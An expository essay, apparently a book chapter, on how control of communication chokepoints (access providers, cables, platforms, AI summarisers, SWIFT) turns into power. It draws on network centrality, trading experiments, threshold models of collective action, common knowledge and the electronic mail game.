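# Control of Communication Chokepoints, Artificial Intelligence and the Concentration of Power

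## The path a message takes and the points where it can be controlled

A communication chokepoint is a point that many messages must pass through and that someone can control. Older examples include post offices and telephone exchanges. Newer ones include internet providers, undersea cables, social media platforms, the software on phones and, increasingly, AI systems that sort or summarise what people receive. Each is a relay, a person, machine or service that receives a message and passes it on. Whoever controls a relay can affect what other people learn and when. Chokepoints therefore matter to the study of power concentration, the process by which a few people gain control over decisions that others can no longer check.

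The holder of a chokepoint can interfere with a message by blocking, delaying or editing it. Suppose the message is a call to a demonstration that reads "Town hall, Saturday, noon." Blocking stops it from reaching its recipients. Delaying makes it arrive late or after other messages, so people read it on Sunday, or find it on Saturday morning under two hundred other posts. Editing changes what it says before anyone reads it, including by summary, translation or omission. For example, noon becomes three o'clock, or a digest mentions "an event in town" and leaves out the place. Observing leaves the message unchanged but lets the holder choose which messages to interfere with. Without it, the holder could interfere only with everything or at random. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues, 2023) divides censorship into prescription (deciding what to suppress),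 identification (finding it in the traffic, which is done by observing) and interference.

### From the sender's phone to the recipient's screen

Suppose the organiser posts the call to a group on a foreign-owned platform. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) divides the machinery involved into endpoints (the devices and servers at either end), the networks between them, and "rendezvous" services that turn a name into a network address. It lists eight ways to stop a single web request, spread across all three. It also notes that anyone who wants to block a request typically has access to only one or two of these components, so who controls each one matters a good deal.

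The organiser owns the phone, but its manufacturer decides what software comes installed, and the state where it is sold can demand additions. Software on the phone can read the text as the organiser types, before any encryption. According to *Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025), a survey of recent practice, South Korea in 2015 required telecommunications companies to install a filtering app on phones sold to people under 19. Hall and colleagues nonetheless regard devices as an awkward place to censor, because mandated software scales poorly and users get round it easily, unless it is preinstalled and hard to reconfigure.

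The app usually belongs to the platform company and reaches the phone through a marketplace such as Apple's or Google's. The marketplace operator does not see the message, but it can withdraw the app from an entire country. The developer can also build a filter into the app itself. Zhang and Sastry describe how YY, a Chinese video-based social network, checks chats against blacklist files on the phone and, when it finds a match, sends the censored text and the user IDs of the sender and receiver to a remote server.

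From the phone, the message goes to an access provider, the mobile or broadband company, which may be private or state-owned. Providers are convenient for governments because they are easy to list and plainly fall under national jurisdiction. A provider can link a subscriber to an IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. A German draft law in the European Commission's register, *Law on the Introduction of IP Address Storage* (2026), would require access providers to store those addresses for police and other authorised bodies. Barnes and colleagues note that one party often sets a rule and another enforces it. This separation shows most clearly at the access provider. In Spain, during the Catalan independence referendum of 2017, domain names were taken away under court warrants and some providers blocked websites.

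Before the phone can send any of the text, it needs the platform's numerical address. It sends the platform's name to a resolver, a server in the domain name system (DNS) that looks up the address. The access provider often runs the resolver. Whoever runs it can see which name the phone requested and when, but not the message, and can return an error, a false address or nothing. The resolver alone gives weak control. Hall and colleagues recount that when Turkey relied on it to block Twitter in March 2014, the block was easy to get round, and Twitter's popularity rose until providers also blocked the numerical addresses. The registries that keep the master lists of names have wider control. If a court makes a registry hand over a domain, the site disappears under that name worldwide, including where its content is legal.

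Networks pass traffic to one another at internet exchange points. Whoever controls an exchange can copy or filter what crosses it, including traffic between users inside one region, which a filter at the international gateway would miss. DE-CIX, a German company, runs the largest such exchange, according to its law firm, Bird & Bird. The firm represented DE-CIX in a suit against the German state over surveillance by the BND, the foreign intelligence service. The government has since drafted a reform of the intelligence services. Henrich reports in *Geheimdienstreform* that the bill spells out the existing rules on tapping exchange points in more detail. According to mobiFlip's *Geheimdienste bekommen deutlich mehr Befugnisse*, the draft allows content to be stored for up to six months and metadata, the data about a message rather than its text, for up to twelve.

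The same reform moves the services from observing towards interfering. According to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026), which reported its adoption in November, the new powers include blocking data streams and disabling servers. The bill also allowed the domestic service to "falsify" information, which is editing in the sense used here. But Henrich explains that the domestic service may act only where bodies such as the police cannot, and that the BND needs a specific threat. His examples for the BND are counter-attacks on hackers and tampering with components, which are very different from filtering out calls to join a demonstration.

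If the platform's servers are on another continent, the message almost certainly travels by submarine cable. These cables carry over 99 per cent of intercontinental data traffic, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Most of the roughly 500 cables are privately owned. Many countries, especially small island states, depend on very few of them, as the agency points out in *International Advisory Body approves landmark report to strengthen submarine cable resilience* (2026). Increasingly, the owners are the platform companies. Mauldin (2026), in *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings*, counts over 60 cables in which Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft has a publicly known stake, compared with 20 on the 2017 list. One company can therefore own the app, the server and part of the cable between them.

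A state's authority over a cable is strongest where the cable comes ashore. The United States licenses landings, and the FCC's *Review of Submarine Cable Landing License Rules and Procedures* (2025) tightened the terms for owners controlled by a "foreign adversary". Such applicants now face a presumption of denial, according to Baldock's *FCC clamps down on foreign adversaries in subsea cable rules*. In June 2026 the FCC extended licensing to the owners and operators of the terminal equipment at the cable's end, according to the law firm note *FCC Establishes New Submarine Cable Licensing Requirements, Seeks Comment on Additional Measures* (2026). A satellite link can bypass the local provider and the landing station, but it replaces them with a single operator that also needs permission. China, for example, has banned Starlink, the largest such service.

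Whoever controls the platform's server typically sees more than anyone controlling another point on the path. The company can read the message unless the app encrypts it from one user's device to the other's, and even then it usually knows who belongs to the group. It can delete the post, suspend the organiser, or rank the post so low that few members see it. Several governments can put pressure on the company at once. These include the government of the country where it is based, that of the country where the server is located, whose police can seize it, and that of the country where the users live, which can cut off access. A Brazilian court ordered access to X cut off when the company declined to appoint a legal representative. The order disconnected about 21 million users, and over 2.5 million of them moved to a rival, Bluesky, within days.

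The same kinds of parties control the recipient's phone as the sender's. If the phone shows an AI-written summary of the group's forty new posts, the company behind the model also becomes the last party to relay the message, and the recipient sees the time and place of the demonstration only if the summary includes them. AI assistants that answer questions about politics are in a similar position.

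### What encryption hides and what a signature proves

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. How much this protects the organiser depends on who has the keys. Ordinary web encryption (HTTPS) protects the message between the phone and the platform's server, so the platform can read it but the access provider, the exchange and the cable owner cannot. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipients' phones have the keys, so the platform cannot read the messages it passes on. Neither kind stops software on the phone from reading the message, because people have to type and read it in plain text.

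Both kinds usually leave details of the connection visible. Networks need the source and destination addresses to deliver data, and Hall and colleagues note that an observer can in most cases infer the website from the destination. The phone also often sends the site's name unencrypted when it opens the connection. Packet sizes and timing remain visible too, and these differ between video and text. Someone watching the organiser's line learns that this subscriber contacted this platform on Thursday evening and sent very little data, but not what the message said.

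Encryption therefore removes a chokepoint holder's ability to pick targets before it removes their ability to interfere. A censor who cannot see which site a connection leads to can still block every connection of that type. In 2020, China blocked all connections that used an early technique for hiding the site's name, including harmless ones. Iran slowed HTTPS traffic to push users back to unencrypted pages, which its filters could read.

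A digital signature lets the recipient detect edits to a message. The sender's software has a pair of linked keys, one private and one public. It uses the private key and the exact text *m* to compute a string of digits, the signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*). Anyone with the public key can run Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if *m* is the text signed with the private key. If someone changes "noon" to "three" after the message is signed, the check fails.

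A valid signature proves that whoever held the private key signed these exact words. It does not prove that the demonstration is genuine or that the key belongs to the organiser, and it does not help someone who never received the message. Tying a key to a name takes a third party. For websites, companies called certificate authorities do this. They are also a chokepoint, because a government that forces one to issue a false certificate may be able to pose as the site and read the traffic. The organiser's signature does not cover a summary or translation of the message, because that is a new text.

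### Hard and soft chokepoints

Zhang and Sastry instead sort these points by how noticeable the interference is and whether the information survives. At a hard chokepoint, censorship is explicit and causes permanent loss. Their examples include a platform's permanent removal of activists' accounts and the blocking of servers that belong to the anonymity networks Tor and I2P, which researchers found in China, Iran, Oman, Qatar and Kuwait. At a soft chokepoint, the interference resembles ordinary network behaviour and is often temporary. Examples include Russia's slowing of Twitter in March 2021 and interference with search results. In a test of 3,160 results, the Chinese search engine Baidu returned 171 links that were inaccessible in China, and Google returned 400. Baidu's users met fewer inaccessible links and so had less reason to suspect that anything was missing.

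The distinction between hard and soft interference captures whether the people affected can tell, which a list of cables and servers leaves out. Zhang and Sastry expect hard interference to provoke angrier reactions than soft, which is plausible, though they argue for it more than they measure it. However, the distinction is a poor way to classify places. Social platforms appear in both classes, since a platform can delete a post or quietly rank it lower. The paper classes app marketplaces and AI models as hard in its introduction and soft in its fourth section. One of the soft types, the "attention honeypot", in which paid commenters or bots draw users away from a topic, does not require control of the platform. The terms describe acts better than places, and the same holder can switch between hard and soft interference from one day to the next.

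When control of a point on this path gives power over who governs is a separate question. Perhaps a dozen companies under several governments handled the organiser's message, and most of them could have stopped it on their own part of the path, but the organiser might still have reached people by knocking on doors. *Few Throats to Choke* (2018), a study of internet routing, found that a few large networks dominate routing and have "a surprising amount of power". It also named the major websites, the internet exchanges and the root servers of the domain name system as rival candidates for the most strategically important position, and judged that who holds that position is as complicated a question online as in the physical world.

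## How a position in a network becomes power over others

How much power a relay gives its holder depends largely on what people could do without it. The organiser of the demonstration could have knocked on doors, but someone with family on another continent needs a phone or internet connection to talk to them. In network theory, people, companies and machines are nodes, and the connections between them are links. Analysts can measure how often a node lies between others and separately test whether any route avoids it. The two methods can give different results about who holds power.

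The measure is betweenness centrality, which the American sociologist Linton Freeman first defined formally in 1977. It counts how many shortest paths between other members of a network run through a given member. For any two other members *s* and *t*, let *n*(*s*,*t*) be the number of shortest paths between them, and *n*ᵢ(*s*,*t*) the number of those that pass through member *i*. Then

B(*i*) = Σ *n*ᵢ(*s*,*t*) / *n*(*s*,*t*)

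where the sum runs over all pairs that do not include *i*. Dividing by the number of such pairs gives a score between 0 and 1. The fraction matters when a pair has several equally short paths. In an example from the online tutorial *Betweenness Centrality*, two shortest paths connect a pair. A node on both paths gets a full point for that pair, and a node on only one gets half a point.

### Being on the path and being the only path

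Suppose ten people are split into two groups of five. Members of a group can talk to each other directly, but a message to the other group has to go through a relay that all ten can reach. The ten people form 45 pairs. Twenty of these are within a group and do not need the relay. The other 25 cross between the groups, and the relay lies on the only shortest path for each of them, so its score is 25/45, or about 0.56.

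If a second, independent relay can also reach all ten people, each cross-group pair has two equally short paths. Each relay is then credited with half of the 25 cross-group pairs, or 12.5 of the 45 pairs overall, which gives it a score of 0.28. (The standard calculation also counts the ten pairs made up of a person and the other relay, which lowers the score to 0.23.) The score has roughly halved, but neither relay's holder can now block messages between the groups, because a sender refused by one relay can use the other. Each relay may still carry half the cross-group traffic, and its holder can read, delay or edit that half until somebody notices.

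LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Betweenness Centrality* gives a more familiar example, in which a professor's request to the chancellor has to pass through several people, any of whom could delay or stop it. If the professor also has a post in the business school, the request can go up through that school too, so the professor depends less on the people in either channel.

A person with a low score can also have complete control over someone else's communication. Suppose ten people all talk to one another and an eleventh talks to only one of them. That go-between can cut the eleventh person off entirely, but lies on the paths between only nine of the 45 pairs of other people. The resulting score of 0.20 is lower than either relay's score in the two-relay network.

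Menger's theorem, which Karl Menger proved in 1927, gives the minimum number of relays someone must remove to block communication between two members with no direct link. That minimum equals the largest number of paths between them that share no relay. In the example, it is one with a single relay and two with a pair of relays. But the theorem does not account for who controls the relays. If one company owns both, or one court can give orders to both, a single decision can separate the groups even though there are two paths between them.

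### What people do with a position in the middle

Neither the score nor the theorem predicts how people behave once they hold such a position. *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, a doctoral thesis by Leavitt (1949), studied this with 100 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They sat in groups of five around a partitioned table and could communicate only by passing written notes through slots. Each person had a card showing five symbols, only one of which appeared on all five cards. Every member of the group had to learn which one it was. Leavitt opened and closed slots to set who could write to whom. In the "wheel", four people could write only to a fifth in the centre. In the "circle", each could write to two neighbours. The "chain" and the "Y" fell in between. Five groups worked in each pattern, and each group solved fifteen problems.

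Of the 25 people who worked in the wheel, 23 named a leader, and all 23 named the person in the centre. In the circle, the nominations were scattered over all five positions. Leavitt moved the positions around the table from group to group, so where people sat does not explain the result. People in the centre of the wheel also rated their enjoyment of the job at 97 out of 100 on average, compared with averages of 20 to 42.5 for the four outer positions.

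This arrangement hurt the wheel groups when the person in the centre made a mistake. In one group, that person mistook incoming notes for answers and passed them on, and the others had no second source to check them against. Circle groups made more errors, 16.6 on average against 9.8 in the wheel, but their members were also more likely to catch one another's errors. Over all the trials, they sent 24 notes recognising a wrong answer, compared with five in the wheel. Power also extended to how members worked. When a member of one wheel group suggested a shortcut that would have saved writing, somebody ordered that member not to use it.

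People still had a good reason to accept the centre. At their best, the wheel groups solved the problem in eight messages, the minimum for five people: four to send the information to the centre and four to send the answer back. The circle groups' best trials took 19.6 messages on average. In theory, the circle was the fastest pattern, because its members could swap information simultaneously and finish in three rounds, but this required everyone to follow the same plan, and no circle group settled on one. The wheel's fastest correct trials averaged 32 seconds and the circle's about 50, although times varied so much that Leavitt did not regard the experiment as a real test of speed.

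Everyone at Leavitt's table wanted the same thing, so the person in the centre gained nothing by holding back an answer. *Trading in Networks* (Choi, Galeotti and Goyal, 2014) reports an experiment in which people in the middle could profit from their position. In it, 156 students at University College London played sessions of 60 rounds, and a computer reassigned their positions every round. A good worth 100 tokens had to travel from a source to a destination through intermediaries, each of whom named a price. The good took the cheapest route if the total price was no more than 100, and only the intermediaries on that route earned anything. The paper calls an intermediary "critical" if it lies on every path between the source and the destination. The single relay in the example above is critical for all 25 cross-group pairs, and neither relay is critical once there are two.

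The theory predicted that whenever trade went through, the intermediaries together would take either all of the value or none of it, but it allowed many ways of dividing the value among them. The experiment used rings, where two routes always compete, and a ring of six hubs with outlying nodes attached, where some hubs cannot be avoided.

| Routes between source and destination | Tokens out of 100 that intermediaries took |
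|---|---|
| Ring of four, two routes | about 5 |
| Rings of six and ten, two routes | 10 to 20 |
| Hub network, two routes, nobody critical | about 28 |
| Hub network, two routes, one or two critical intermediaries | 62 to 83 |
| Hub network, one route, two critical intermediaries | about 96 |
| Hub network, one route, one critical intermediary | 99 |

In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, where critical and non-critical intermediaries worked on the same route, the critical ones took between 67 and 80 per cent of the payments in the last twenty rounds. In one arrangement, the critical intermediary charged about 50 tokens, the other intermediary on the shorter route charged about 24, and the three on the longer route charged about 8 each. A lone critical intermediary behaved more harshly than people usually do in "dictator games", where one player decides how to split a sum with another.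 The researchers suggest that players came to see a good position as something they had earned.

Trade still went through in about 95 per cent of rounds in the hub network. The intermediaries earned nothing from a blocked trade, so they rarely blocked one. They profited because the other side had no alternative. The holder of a communication chokepoint may likewise get concessions while nearly all the traffic keeps flowing, in which case counting blocked messages would understate the holder's power.

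These results come from small networks in which every player could see the position of the source and destination. *Trading in Complex Networks* reports similar pricing experiments in large, complex networks and finds that location was not an important determinant of price. The results may differ because large networks usually offer several routes, so few traders are critical, but the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. The evidence supports the claim that people who cannot be bypassed charge much more than those who can, but it does not show that every central position is profitable.

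### Why traffic gathers at hubs

Growing networks often concentrate traffic in a few relays, even though spreading it over many would make people less dependent on any one of them. In the simplest model of "preferential attachment", each new node links to existing nodes with a probability proportional to the number of links they already have. A node with ten links is ten times as likely to get the next one as a node with one. Small early advantages therefore grow, and a few hubs end up with far more links than the other nodes, even if nobody plans or wants this.

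*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) builds a theory of state power on this tendency and gives further reasons why hubs grow. A service becomes more useful as others join it, centralised systems are cheaper to run, and well-connected nodes have more information, which makes them more attractive to connect to. An established hub is also hard to replace because a challenger has to persuade many users to switch at the same time.

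SWIFT, the main network through which banks send one another payment instructions, became a hub that banks depend on, although its founders created it to avoid such dependence. In the 1970s, the bank now called Citibank developed its own messaging system. According to Farrell and Newman, its American and European competitors feared becoming dependent on that system and set up SWIFT as a cooperative, with headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. SWIFT sent its first message in 1977, when about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016, it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. In 1997, the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopolistic position and had to open its membership. This strengthened SWIFT, because still more institutions joined and came to depend on it.

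The internet followed a similar course. Traffic collected in a few places, including the long-distance cables and exchange points on the organiser's path, although many people in the 1990s believed that no government could control the network. Its protocols can send a message around a broken link, but only if a separate route has room for the traffic. In 2008, a ship's anchor cut two cables off Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia.

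### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways in which a state can use a hub. The state can collect information from around the world as it passes through the hub, which they call the "panopticon effect" after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few observers can watch everyone. It can also deny others access to the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

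To exploit the panopticon or chokepoint effect, a state needs physical or legal control over a hub, not just a hub on its territory. It also needs domestic institutions that are able and permitted to use that control. European privacy law, for example, limits what data internet companies may collect and store, which makes it harder for European governments to exploit the panopticon effect. If several states share control of the hubs, they may have to act together.

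In this theory, a state's power therefore depends on its position in the network as well as the size of its economy. A large country can close its own market to an adversary, but the adversary can trade with someone else. A state that controls a hub can interfere with dealings between two other countries. It can also use information that private companies gathered for their own purposes, which can be far more than its own agencies could collect.

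SWIFT is the main test case. In 1992, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, asked for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone operator, and that governments should ask the banks. It kept refusing until after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the US Treasury issued subpoenas. These were especially hard to resist because SWIFT kept a mirror copy of its records in Virginia. For years, it secretly supplied data that the Treasury used to trace terrorist financing. When the programme became public, some European politicians objected on civil liberties grounds, but the dominant coalition in the EU quietly accepted it in return for a share of the results.

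The chokepoint effect came later and was public. In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions relied on SWIFT. In January 2012, a private American campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, wrote to SWIFT and accused it of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. In February, a US Senate committee adopted language that would have allowed sanctions against SWIFT itself. In March, the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving Iranian institutions on its sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected them, which cut off Iran's central bank and other major banks from the international payment system. Restoring their access became a key point in the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear agreement.

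This fits the theory well, although it does not isolate the effect of disconnection. Iran was also under other sanctions, and nobody can observe how it would have negotiated had its banks stayed connected. Events in 2018 complicate the condition about shared control. Farrell and Newman reason that the United States might have struggled to act alone in 2012 against determined European opposition, since SWIFT is based in Europe. But when the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018 and threatened to restore the restrictions, SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions despite EU resistance. Its publicly stated reason was to protect the stability of the financial system. The harm that American sanctions could do to SWIFT mattered more than the location of its head office.

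The internet is the contrasting case. The theory predicts that the United States could observe traffic through its companies without its allies' consent, but could not use the same companies to cut other countries off. According to Farrell and Newman, successive American governments did largely refrain from overt pressure. In a rare exception, an American official asked Twitter during the 2009 protests in Iran to postpone maintenance that would have taken the service offline. The request was controversial, and officials did not publicly repeat it.

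This part of the test is weaker than the SWIFT case because American restraint has two explanations that are hard to separate. The government had few legal tools for compelling technology companies to act. It also believed that an open internet served its commercial and political interests, and it worried that other states would impose controls if they saw the network as an American instrument. The distinction matters because limits on a government's power last longer than its judgements about its interests. Farrell and Newman present their two cases as a check on whether the theory is plausible, and two cases cannot establish much more than that.

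### Britain's telegraph cables in 1914

States used communication hubs in this way long before the internet. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications on which international trade relied. The historian Nicholas Lambert, whom Farrell and Newman cite, describes extensive British plans to exploit this position to disrupt adversaries' economies. London was also the centre of finance and insurance. Another historian they cite, Harold James, argues that this gave British planners a unique view of where strategic goods were going and how to interrupt them.

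On 5 August 1914, within hours of Britain's declaration of war, a British cable ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to send its overseas messages by radio, which anyone with a receiver could pick up, or over neutral countries' cables, some of which ran through Britain. Cutting the cables helped isolate Germany from overseas correspondents and pushed its messages onto routes where British codebreakers could intercept them. Iran similarly drove internet users off encrypted web pages by slowing those pages.

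The best-known result came in January 1917, when British codebreakers intercepted a telegram from Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, proposing an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the war. Germany had sent it over an American diplomatic line that passed through London. American newspapers published the telegram on 1 March, and the United States declared war on Germany on 6 April. Germany's resumption of unrestricted submarine warfare in February also contributed to that decision. Britain was able to learn of the proposal and choose when to reveal it partly because it had cut Germany's own cables two and a half years earlier.

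### Whether others build around the hub

Using a hub against people gives them a reason to leave it. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed the liberal theory of interdependence that Farrell and Newman criticise, expected inequalities in global networks to shrink as new connections filled the gaps. They also saw several possible hubs, while others saw only an American one. If they are right, a chokepoint loses value each time its holder uses it against others, and the power it gives should fade.

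There is evidence that people respond this way. The historian Heidi Tworek has argued that Germany tried to develop wireless technology in response to Britain's control of the cables. The banks that feared Citibank's system built SWIFT. In 2018, after the renewed pressure over Iran, the German foreign minister Heiko Maas called for European payment channels less exposed to the United States. China kept out the large American internet companies and developed its own.

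These cases also show how difficult and slow it can be to build a bypass. SWIFT sent its first message four years after its founding, and it took until around 2000 for nearly all major financial institutions to use it. China's alternative depended on a large home market and on state powers that small countries and liberal democracies would find much harder to use. In 2019, Farrell and Newman doubted whether the EU could build the institutions it needed for its payment channels, given its internal disputes and American pressure on individual members. They accept that networks may change in the longer term, but argue that hubs resist disruption in the short and medium term, which can be long enough to win a war or force a negotiation.

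A new route can also expose its users to surveillance. Wireless freed German messages from the cables but made them easier to intercept. SWIFT freed banks from relying on a competitor but later gave governments a single place to monitor their messages. By Menger's theorem, a bypass removes the power to block only if it adds a path that shares no relay with the old one. A rival network that replaces the old hub adds no such path, so whoever controls the new hub can cut off its users.

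How others react probably depends on which power the holder uses. Iran's disconnection from SWIFT was public, and Iranian banks knew at once what they had lost. The US Treasury's access to SWIFT data stayed secret for years, so the people it affected had no reason to look for another route. When the programme became known, most institutions stayed. One case cannot establish a rule, but it suggests that a state may keep its hub longer if it only watches others than if it cuts them off.

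## Why taking and keeping political power depends on messages

Rulers need many people to obey them, and each person decides whether to obey partly by guessing what the others will do. A resident who would join a demonstration of ten thousand may avoid one of ten, because the police can easily arrest ten people. A colonel who dislikes the president may still defend him if the other colonels seem likely to. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, calls these coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part in a joint action only if others do.

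People in a coordination problem already want to act together and need only the assurance that the others will join in, which they usually get from messages. In a free-rider problem, by contrast, people would rather leave the work to others whatever those others do, and they won't help without a reward or a penalty.

Obedience works in the same way. Chwe quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that if each man in a group believes all the others will obey someone who claims to be their superior, then all of them will obey. This can happen even if they all dislike him. Chwe also cites the political theorist Russell Hardin, who says that a state depends on coordination within the government and a lack of coordination among potential opponents. Whoever controls a chokepoint can help with both by keeping officials in touch with one another and stopping opponents from communicating.

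### A crowd of 100 people

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed how much can depend on a single person. He gave each member of a crowd a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a riot before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start rioting alone, while someone with a threshold of 99 in a crowd of 100 will join only after everyone else has joined.

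Suppose 100 people have the thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and eventually all 100 are rioting. In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of the crowd whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share that has joined by step *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

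and the crowd stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

Granovetter then replaced the person with threshold 1 with another who has threshold 2. The person with threshold 0 still breaks the window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so no one joins. He imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

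His model assumes that everybody can see how many others have joined. If the person with threshold 1 never learns that the first person has acted, participation stops at one, as in the altered crowd. Nobody's opinion has changed, and the other 99 people would still have joined had the news reached that person. Much depends on when the news fails to get through. If the person who misses it has threshold 50, 50 people join before the riot stalls.

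Real crowds are less fragile than this one, which has only one person at each threshold. If several people shared each low threshold, a censor would have to keep the news from all of them. Granovetter also tried bell-shaped distributions, with most thresholds near an average of 25. These crowds can also be fragile, but only near a tipping point. When the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds spread, was below about 12.2, the riot stopped at six people or fewer, but just above that value almost all 100 joined.

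People also sometimes act against their thresholds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated crowds at Granovetter's tipping point and gave each person a small chance, averaging 3 per cent, of joining too early, or of holding back or dropping out when the threshold had been met. When people followed their thresholds exactly, about a quarter of the crowds of 100 reached nearly everyone and the rest failed. With the errors added, participation reached everyone within 25 steps, because somebody usually joined early when it would otherwise have stalled. Crowds of 1,000 needed only ten steps, while groups of ten remained hard to predict.

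These results come from a simulation, in which errors did not raise participation in every crowd. When Macy and Evtushenko removed one threshold at random from the 0-to-99 crowd, errors made the outcome more predictable but left average participation at around half. The results suggest that silencing a few early participants works better against small groups than against a large, willing crowd. They also suggest that delaying a crowd can help the authorities, since police may arrive before a crowd that needs 25 rounds has filled the square.

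### Knowing that others know

In Granovetter's crowd, people join one after another and can watch the numbers grow. The organiser of the town hall demonstration faces a harder problem, because people have to decide at home, before they can see who has come. A resident who reads "Town hall, Saturday, noon" needs to know that others have read it. Those others will come only if they expect company, so the resident also needs to know that they know others have read it, and so on. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

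Chwe illustrates the difference with two colleagues on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement calls out to invite them both for a drink, and each wants to get off only if the other does. If one hears the call but cannot tell whether the other heard it, he stays on. If he sees the other look up but cannot tell whether the other has seen him, he still has reason to stay. If they make eye contact as the friend calls, each sees that the other has seen him, and both can get off confident that the other will too.

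A ruler can therefore prevent coordination without hiding the facts. For nearly thirty years, the Egyptian government kept the price of a loaf of bread constant. When President Anwar Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots followed. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaf had shrunk or tasted different, but they could not tell how many others had noticed. Chwe similarly argues that mass meetings, publications, flags and even graffiti are censored because people who receive a message through them also learn that others have received it.

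People can badly misjudge one another's opinions when they lack such signals. In a 1972 survey that Chwe cites, 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 per cent believed that most whites in their area did. Some scholars explain the sudden collapse of eastern Europe's communist governments similarly. They argue that dissatisfaction was widespread, but few people knew how widespread until communication improved.

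The holder of a chokepoint could exploit this by delivering every message but hiding its recipients from one another. Chwe compares an email that lists all its recipients with one that conceals them. Both deliver the same text, but only the first lets readers see who else received it. Similarly, a platform could show the organiser's post to every member of the group but remove the replies and the count of people attending, which are evidence that others have read the call.

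Common knowledge also changes which network positions are useful. A well-connected hub spreads news quickly, but its contacts may be strangers who cannot tell what the others have heard. In a close group, where a person's friends are also friends with each other, news travels outward more slowly, but members know what the others know. Chwe uses this difference to explain why studies often find that close ties are better for organising.

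Chwe accepts that people seldom think through endless layers of "she knows that I know". They learn from experience which situations are public, much as drivers stop at a red light without working out what other drivers expect of them. Laboratory experiments support his view that public messages help people coordinate. More participants attempted a risky joint choice after a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than after a messenger told each of them.

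### The electronic mail game

Without publicity, people might try to rely on private confirmations instead. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that in theory even a very long exchange of confirmations can fail. His game involves two players whose computers exchange messages, but the players could also be two protest groups, one in the north of a town and one in the south.

On a given Saturday, the police are at least as likely to guard the square as to leave it open, and only the northern group finds out which they have done. If both groups go to an open square, each gains 10 points. A group that goes alone or to a guarded square loses 20, and a group that stays at home gets 0. When the square is open, the northern group's phone automatically sends a message to the southern group's phone. That phone automatically confirms, the first phone confirms the confirmation, and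 so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost.

1. Suppose the southern group receives nothing. Either the square is guarded or the first message went missing. The first explanation is far more likely, so the group stays at home.
2. Suppose the square is open but the northern group gets no confirmation. Either its own message went missing, which has probability *ε* = 0.01, or the message arrived and the reply went missing, which has probability (1 − *ε*)*ε* = 0.0099. The chance that the southern group received nothing is therefore 1/(2 − *ε*), or about 50.25 per cent. In that case the southern group stays at home, as step 1 showed. Even if it would come in the other case, going is worth at most 0.4975 × 10 − 0.5025 × 20, which is about −5. The northern group stays at home.
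3. Suppose the southern group receives the first message, but nothing after its confirmation. By the same arithmetic, its confirmation probably went missing, which leaves the northern group in the position of step 2. The southern group stays at home too.

The same argument applies after two, three or a thousand messages. With a 1 per cent loss rate, an average of 99 messages arrive before one is lost. Both groups then know that the square is open, and know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers. They still stay at home, because whoever is waiting for the latest reply always has slightly more reason to think that their own message was lost than that the reply was.

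This result depends on several assumptions. One is that a group loses more by acting alone than it gains by acting together. If going alone lost a group only 5 points, a northern group without confirmation would expect to gain about 2.5 by going, provided that the southern group went whenever it received the first message. Both could then turn up after a single delivered message. The result also assumes that each group reasons through every layer and trusts the other to do the same. A group that decides three confirmations are enough breaks this chain of reasoning, and if the other group expects this, both may go.

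The original result also depends on the news starting with one side and travelling back and forth. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) has a mediator inform both players on equal terms instead. If few enough messages fail, the players can then coordinate on the riskier and more rewarding action, even though they lack common knowledge. However, Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, found that the original result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and that it extends to more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

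Taken literally, the game greatly exaggerates how easily a censor could stop a protest. It implies that making private messages very slightly unreliable would be enough, yet people do arrange risky meetings over imperfect phone lines. Still, the game helps explain why one announcement in the square may bring out more people than a hundred private assurances, especially where the police punish those who arrive alone. Protesters can also rely on precedent, as in Leipzig in 1989, where the Monday demonstrations had a regular day and a familiar starting point, so people knew where to go without a fresh call each week.

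### Coups and the expectations of officers

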